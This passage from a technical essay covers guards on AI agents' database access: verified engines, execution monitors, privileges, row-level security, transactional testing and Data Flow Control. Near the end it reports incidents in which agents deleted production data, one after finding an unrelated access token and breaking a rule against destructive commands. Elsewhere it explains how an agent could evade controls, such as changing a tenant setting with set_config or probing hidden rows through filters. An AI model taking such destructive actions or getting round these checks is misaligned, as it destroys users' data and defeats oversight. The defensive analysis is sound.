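Verus also checks that the program has no memory errors and that it terminates, assuming there is enough memory. The program may still stop with an error if an intermediate number becomes too large. The guarantees depend on the formal description of SQL, the translation program, Verus, the solver, the Rust compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

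Lao and Trummer's agents completed all 22 query templates of TPC-H and all six of SEC-EDGAR, a newer benchmark with financial data. On a TPC-H database of about 115 gigabytes, the verified programs were on average 5.69 times as fast as DuckDB and 2.22 times as fast as Umbra, another database system. Bespoke OLAP, which tests its generated code but doesn't prove it correct, gave wrong answers on permitted data for 16 of the 28 templates. One of its programs was written as if no order could have more than 64 lines.

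The TPC-H programs cost $3,219, or about $146 per template. That is far too expensive for a query that an agent runs once, but it may be worthwhile for a procedure that runs millions of times. The median program has 9,200 lines, 70% of them specifications, contracts and proofs. The agents also produced a general engine, which cost $2,833 and executes any query in the supported part of SQL without a new proof. It doesn't support window functions, among other things.

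A verified engine doesn't make a query safe. If the agent asks for tenant 8's orders, the engine returns exactly those. But it would fix a weakness of the equivalence tools, whose proofs are about a model of SQL that a real database may not match because of bugs. If a guard's prover used the same formal description of SQL as the engine, its conclusions would apply to what the engine does.

The proofs don't limit running time either. The first TPC-H programs were fast on the original database, but on databases that agents had built to expose the programs' weaknesses, 595 of 750 runs were very slow, which usually meant they took over ten times as long as the fastest system. After the agents revised the programs and their proofs, no runs were very slow.

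*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) applies the idea more loosely to data lakehouses, which combine large file stores with database functions. In its prototype, agents repair data pipelines, the programs that prepare and move data, and correctness checks replace a formal proof. These checks are much easier to write than a proof, but passing them on today's data does not guarantee correct results on other data. A follow-up paper, *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2025), puts more emphasis on transactions and on isolating agents' work.

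### Wrong specifications

A valid proof of the wrong statement gives no protection. If an administrator asks for a refund limit of 500 and the language model writes 5,000, the policy neither allows everything nor forbids everything, so a check for those two extremes misses the error, and someone has to read the policy to catch it.

The assumptions can also be wrong. Ai's semantic model relies on its author to specify which joins can multiply rows, and if the author is wrong, the compiler produces inflated totals. Where possible, designers should declare such facts as keys so that the database enforces them. Lao and Trummer's description of SQL could differ from what PostgreSQL does, and they list its validation as future work, though their programs matched DuckDB's results on every database they tested.

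Formal proofs can reveal mistakes in a design before anyone relies on it. Proving properties of Cedar revealed several bugs, and random tests comparing the Lean model with the Rust code found nearly two dozen more. That effort is worthwhile for a language that many organisations share. A policy for one shop has fewer readers and tests, so it helps to keep it as short as the rule for tenant 7.

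## Controls that act while the query runs

A control that acts during execution has to cover only the instance that the query is about to read or change, whereas a check before execution has to cover every instance that the constraints permit. For the row policy, the database can therefore test whether $Q(I) \subseteq P(I)$ by running both queries on that one instance and comparing the results.

Checking a query while it runs avoids much of the undecidability. No algorithm can decide in general whether a query that encodes a tile puzzle would return a row on any possible tables. But such a query always finishes on given tables, so a runtime control can run it and check whether a forbidden row appears. For a fixed query, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tables.

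The test result holds only for the rows present when the test runs. This hardly matters for a query that an agent runs once, but a report that runs every night needs a new test each time. A query that simulates a computer may run forever even when the database contents are known, so it still needs a timeout.

Disclosure also can't be decided from the current data alone, because it depends on what the answer would have been with other data. Suppose a control runs the agent's query and withholds the result if it contains another tenant's row. The agent asks for orders with `tenant = 7 OR amount > 1000000`. If the control withholds the result, it discloses that some other tenant has an order above a million.

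### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do later or would have done with other input. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, meaning policies that every forbidden run breaks at a definite point, after which nothing can make the run acceptable.

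One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file, so the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read one. Basin et al. (2012) give access rules that depend on a program's history as another example. A statement timeout can enforce the rule "no query runs for more than 60 seconds", which is a safety property. The requirement that every query finishes is not a safety property, because a query that is still running might yet finish.

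Whether an answer reveals a hidden value depends on the answers in other possible runs, so rules about information flow are not safety properties. A monitor observes only one run, so it can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on reading any of tenant 8's rows.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), compared monitors with static analysis and with program rewriting, which changes a program before it runs so that it can't break the policy:

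| Mechanism | Policies it can enforce |
|---|---|
| Static analysis | Exactly the decidable ones |
| Execution monitor | Some of the co-recursively enumerable ones, including nearly all decidable ones |
| Program rewriting | A set that matches no class of the arithmetic hierarchy, the standard ranking of undecidable problems |

A policy is co-recursively enumerable if some procedure rejects every program that violates it, though the procedure may run forever on programs that comply. An unlimited search for counterexamples is such a procedure. A monitor avoids the endless search because it runs alongside the program and intervenes only when the program is about to do something forbidden.

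A monitor must also be able to intervene in time, which is why the word "some" appears in the table. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to programs and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has finished with the resource, the policy requires the announcement to be true. The monitor can detect a false announcement only when the program uses the resource again, and by then the service may have lent it to another program.

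A rewriter must make every program satisfy the policy without changing the behaviour of programs that already satisfied it. In one example from Hamlen and colleagues, a directory contains a secret file, and a program's behaviour must not depend on whether the file exists. No monitor can enforce this policy, and deciding whether a program complies is as hard as deciding whether two programs are equivalent. But a rewriter can enforce it by removing the file from every directory listing. Programs that didn't depend on the file behave as before, and the others can no longer detect it.

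The same method works for the tenant policy. A database can replace each table in the agent's query with the view of tenant 7's rows and run the new query. It doesn't need to decide whether the two queries are equivalent.

Schneider's monitors can only stop a program. A monitor that can also hold actions back and release them later can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. Databases do this with transactions, groups of statements whose changes either all become permanent at the commit or are all discarded. Suppose an agent that charges a gift card must also record an order. Just after the charge, the agent has broken this rule but can still comply by recording the order. The database can let the agent continue, then undo the charge (a rollback) if no order follows.

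### Privileges and read-only transactions

Privileges control which commands and columns a database account may use. In PostgreSQL, the designers can give the agent's account, here `agent7`, two columns of a table:

```
GRANT SELECT (id, tenant) ON customers TO agent7
```

If the agent's account lacks the privilege to read `email`, the condition `email LIKE 'a%'` causes an error, because PostgreSQL requires that privilege for every column a query mentions. A static analyzer can apply the same rule, but the database uses its own parser and catalogue, so it interprets names the same way when it checks privileges as when it runs the query. By default, though, a view reads its tables with its owner's privileges, so a carelessly written view can expose columns that the agent's account may not read directly.

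A `SELECT` can change data by calling a function. A static check of the query can read only the function's name, such as `archive_order`, but if the query runs in a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL raises an error as soon as the function tries to write to an ordinary table.

The agent must not be able to end the read-only transaction. If the guard forwards several statements at once, the agent can send `COMMIT` and then a `DELETE`, which runs in a new transaction with the default settings. An account without write privileges blocks that `DELETE`, but not writes by functions that run with their owner's privileges. The read-only transaction blocks those writes, so it makes sense to use both. Neither prevents a function from sending a web request or writing through a second connection to the database.

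### Row-level security

Row-level security adds a condition to every use of a table. For the agent of tenant 7, the designers would write

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders TO agent7
  USING (tenant = 7)
```

and a matching policy for `customers`. PostgreSQL then applies the condition wherever the agent's query uses the table, including in subqueries. The agent may write `tenant IN (7)`, filter through a join or forget the filter altogether. The query that tests whether tenant 8 has an order above a million then always returns nothing.

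The policy covers writes too. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer = 10` deletes only tenant 7's orders for that customer, and `UPDATE orders SET tenant = 8 WHERE id = 1` fails because the new row would violate the policy.

Constraints are an exception, because PostgreSQL has to check them against all rows. If the agent tries to insert an order with `id` 2, the database reports a duplicate key, which reveals that another tenant has an order with that number. Cascades also ignore the policy, so deleting customer 10 can delete an order that belongs to tenant 8. Requiring an order and its customer to share a tenant keeps cascades from crossing tenants, and including the tenant in the key of `orders` lets two tenants use the same order number without an error.

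The policy doesn't apply to administrators or, by default, to the table's owner, so the agent needs its own account. Many applications instead use one account for all tenants and store the tenant number in a session setting that the policy reads. An agent that writes its own SQL could use `set_config` to change that number to 8 and gain access to tenant 8's rows.

Another drawback is that the agent gets no error when the policy hides rows. If someone asks it to compare the shop's sales with tenant 8's, the database returns null for tenant 8's total, and the agent may report that tenant 8 has sold nothing. Blockaid avoids this by blocking such queries and returning an error.

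### Testing a write before it becomes permanent

A runtime control doesn't have to derive a write's weakest precondition. It can make the change inside a transaction and test the rule on the result:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE cards SET balance = balance - 50 WHERE owner = 10;
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cards WHERE balance < 0;
```

If the count is zero, the control sends `COMMIT`; otherwise, it sends `ROLLBACK`. This also works for recursive writes and triggers, whose preconditions may be impossible to express in first-order logic. The control must send the final command itself because an agent could commit without waiting for the test.

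The same arrangement can limit the number of rows a write affects. PostgreSQL reports how many rows a `DELETE` removed, and the control can roll the deletion back if the count is above, say, ten. The count leaves out rows deleted by cascades and triggers, so the control also has to count the rows in the related tables before and after the deletion.

The database can do some of this testing itself. It can postpone a foreign key check until the commit, which lets an agent add an order before its customer. A postponed trigger can test a rule that ordinary constraints can't express, such as "the refunds for an order never exceed its amount".

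Simultaneous writes can get past such a trigger. Suppose order 1 has an amount of 50, and two agents each refund 30 at the same moment. In each transaction, the trigger counts only that transaction's refund and gets a total of 30, so both commit and the shop pays out 60. PostgreSQL cancels one of the transactions if both use its strictest isolation level, `SERIALIZABLE`.

A person can approve a change before the commit, but until then the transaction locks the rows it has changed, and anyone else writing to those rows has to wait. A review that takes an hour therefore needs a separate copy of the database. Some database services can create such a copy, called a branch, within seconds because it shares unchanged data with the original. The agent makes its changes on the branch, someone inspects the result, and the same statements then run on the real database.

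The real data may have changed since the trial run on a branch, so the final run needs its own test before the commit. A branch also doesn't protect against disclosure, because it contains every tenant's rows. If a trigger sends emails, a trial run may send real messages to customers.

Prisma, which makes database software for developers, builds tests into each schema change. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), written by the engineering lead for Prisma's open-source database library, describes how version 8 adds a column named `phone`. The library tests that the column is missing, adds it, then tests that it exists. If the last test fails, the library aborts and leaves the database unchanged. Madden also announced a service that will try each change on a copy of the production database (the one real users depend on).

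### Policies on how rows combine

Row-level security controls which rows a query may read. Some rules instead let a query read the rows but restrict what it does with them. Summers and Wu developed Data Flow Control for rules of this kind. Its policies set conditions on the source rows used to produce each result row.

Database researchers call this link between source and result rows provenance, and they write it as a polynomial. Suppose a query joins customer $c$ to two orders, $o_1$ and $o_2$, and adds up the amounts. The total has the provenance $c \cdot o_1 + c \cdot o_2$. If the optimizer adds up the orders before the join, the total is the same but its provenance is $c \cdot (o_1 + o_2)$. The first expression has four symbols and the second has three, so the verdict of a policy that counted symbols would depend on the optimizer. Summers and Wu therefore apply policies to the list of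 multiplied-out terms, $c \cdot o_1$ and $c \cdot o_2$, which is the same for both plans.

A policy names its source tables, a condition, and what to do if the condition fails. The system can drop the offending row, cancel the query, or call a function that repairs the row. In the meal deduction example, the tax agent copies rows from `Receipts` into `Expenses`, and a function predicts what share of each receipt was for business. The policy names `Receipts` as its source and applies to writes into `Expenses`. A row passes if its business share is at most 50% or if the receipt isn't for a meal, and otherwise the system drops it. A static check can't use the predicted shares because they are only available at runtime. When the system drops a meal, the user loses the whole deduction, although the law allows half, so a function that sets the share to 50% would be more useful here.

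A policy, like any specification, doesn't work as intended if it contains a mistake. Summers and Wu also print a version that asks a language model whether a receipt is for a meal, but the test is reversed, so the policy would exempt meals and limit all other expenses.

### How the rewriting works

Recording the full provenance of every result can make queries up to 10,000 times slower. Passant, Summers and Wu's prototype, avoids this by rewriting the query so that it computes only what the policy needs. Suppose a policy says that every result row must come from tenant 7's orders alone, and the agent asks for each customer's total. One possible rewriting is

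```
SELECT customer, total FROM (
  SELECT customer, SUM(amount) AS total,
    MIN(tenant) AS low, MAX(tenant) AS high
  FROM orders GROUP BY customer) AS t
WHERE low = 7 AND high = 7
```

The database reads `orders` once, computes the smallest and largest tenant number along with each total, and drops any total that includes another tenant's order. This works for functions that can combine partial results, such as counts, sums and maxima. For others, Passant may have to read the source table a second time.

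Summers and Wu measured the overhead on DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server, using queries from the TPC-H benchmark. On average, the rewritten queries were as fast as the originals or slightly faster. In a more detailed test on DuckDB, the overhead stayed below 10% for all queries but one, which contains an `EXISTS` that Passant has to turn into a join. An older method that records provenance slowed two of the queries by 2,000% to 75,000%. The test policy required only that a maximum quantity be at least 1, so it never removed a row. Summers and Wu chose such policies because removing rows could make a query faster and hide the overhead.

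Enforcing many policies can take as little work as enforcing one if they differ only in a number. For example, if a million users each set a minimum number of people that a total must cover, the system only has to enforce the highest minimum.

Summers and Wu also compared Passant with language models. In one test, the models received a query, the first 100 rows of its result and up to 32 simple policies, such as a limit on the average quantity. They were less accurate than Passant and orders of magnitude slower. But nobody can reliably work out an average over the source rows from part of a result, so the test is weak evidence of the models' judgement. In another test, 1,000 updates moved records between stages of a process, and 30% of the moves were illegal. GPT-5.2, now an old model, got every case right, though a model that does so can still get later cases wrong. Passant also got every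 case right and was about a hundred times faster.

### Limits of Data Flow Control

Passant handles only monotonic queries, roughly those in which adding source rows never removes a row from the result. It doesn't support `NOT EXISTS`, recursion or window functions. If the agent asks for customers who have never ordered from tenant 8, the result depends on orders that don't exist, so there are no source rows for a policy to test. Researchers have proposed several definitions of provenance for such queries, but none suits every purpose.

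Policies also apply to one query at a time, so a rule that every total must cover at least two customers doesn't stop the agent from subtracting one total from another to find what one customer spent.

Even a single dropped row can reveal something. Under the tenant policy above, the agent runs

```
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders
WHERE tenant = 7 OR amount > 1000000
```

If another tenant has an order above a million, the sum combines different tenants' orders, so Passant drops it. Otherwise the agent gets tenant 7's total. The agent could work out the amount of the other tenants' largest order by repeating the query with different limits. Row-level security prevents this because the query gives the same result whether or not such an order exists. The designers should use row-level security for rows that the agent must know nothing about, and Data Flow Control for rules about how other rows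 may be combined.

### Which database the connection reaches

`DELETE FROM orders` may be sensible for cleaning up a test database and disastrous on the production one. The connection determines which database the statement reaches, and because the two often have the same schema, neither the statement's text nor the schema shows which one it will be. In three incidents in 2026, AI agents destroyed production data with commands whose danger depended on facts of this kind.

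On 26 February, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a website with Terraform. Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file that lists what it manages. According to *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev published as alexeyondata, the agent had created duplicate resources because the state file was on an old computer. While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev gave it an archive with the old file. The agent put that file in place and ran `terraform destroy`, which deleted everything the file listed, including the database of a course platform with two and a half years of student work.

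The automated backups disappeared too, but Amazon Web Services found a copy that its customer could not see and restored it after 24 hours. Nolan (2026) also reported the incident in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, for *Fortune*. The command `terraform destroy` is the same whatever the state file contains, so a check on the command alone could only allow it everywhere or forbid it everywhere. Deletion protection on the database would have blocked the command, and Grigorev has since turned it on. He also keeps backups outside Terraform and tests every night that one can be restored.

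The second case began with a login problem in a test environment at PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. Crane, who founded the company, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the deletion request to Railway, the hosting company. The volume held the production database and its backups. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, though a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

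Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent's token had access to the whole account and that the deletion took effect immediately. Crane complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to particular operations or environments, but Abdelwahab says that tokens for a single environment existed and that Railway's site didn't make the option clear. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion. A guard on SQL would not have helped, because the agent never sent any SQL.

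Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Railway now waits 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, even when a program makes the request (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

In July, an agent reportedly mistook a production database for a temporary one. The evidence is weaker here because it comes from a developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) summarises for a Russian security news site in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Claude Opus 5 was working on a personal web project and ran Prisma's `migrate diff` command, which compares versions of a schema. The older Prisma version does this using a scratch database that it wipes at the start of every run. The agent had entered the production database's address as the scratch database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. The developer recovered most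 of the data from backups and other sources.

An account without permission to drop tables or delete rows on the production database would have stopped this command. Madden mentions what appears to be the same incident and says that Prisma 8 compares schema versions without a scratch database. It also stores a version marker in each database and rejects a schema change planned for a different version. This catches many wrong database addresses, but not when the test and production databases are at the same version.

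The most reliable control for mix-ups between test and production databases is to give the agent credentials that work only on the test database. If the agent uses the production address, the login fails. Instructions are not a substitute, since PocketOS's agent broke a rule against destructive commands.

### Effects that a rollback can't reach

A rollback undoes changes to the database but not actions taken outside it. If the agent emails a customer to confirm a refund and the transaction then fails, the customer still has the email. Designers can avoid this by having the agent write the message to a table in the same transaction as the refund. A separate program sends messages from that table only after the commit, so a rollback removes the message along with the refund.

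A rollback also can't remove what the agent has already read from its context. A control that stops a query after 1,000 rows has already let those rows through, unless it holds back the whole result until the query ends. Once a row is in the model's context, the agent may repeat it in an answer or send it to another tool, and the database can't prevent that.

Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour window, similarly helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Restoring a whole volume to an earlier state discards any changes customers have made since then.

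### Changes between the check and the run

A proof that a query is safe on every permitted instance stays valid when rows change but can fail when the schema changes. Suppose a guard approves `SELECT address FROM contacts` while the view shows only tenant 7's customers, and a designer then redefines the view to show everyone's. The same query now returns other tenants' addresses. Dropping a constraint can also invalidate any proof that relied on it.

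In PostgreSQL, the guard can prevent this by opening a transaction and locking the tables and views before it reads their definitions. The lock lets others read and write rows but makes changes to columns, constraints or view definitions wait until the transaction ends. If the guard checks and runs the query inside that transaction, the check still applies when the query runs. PostgreSQL has no such lock for functions, so someone could replace a function between the check and the run. The agent's account should therefore not be allowed to change functions, and anyone else who changes one should pause the agent first.

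An ordinary write can make a test on the actual data outdated, for example when a customer spends from a gift card just after the guard has read its balance. To prevent this, the guard has to lock the row first or put the condition into the statement itself. For permissions that depend on earlier answers, as in Blockaid, the guard would have to reread the relevant rows in the same transaction as the new query. That is practical for one order, but an agent's session may depend on hundreds of earlier answers.
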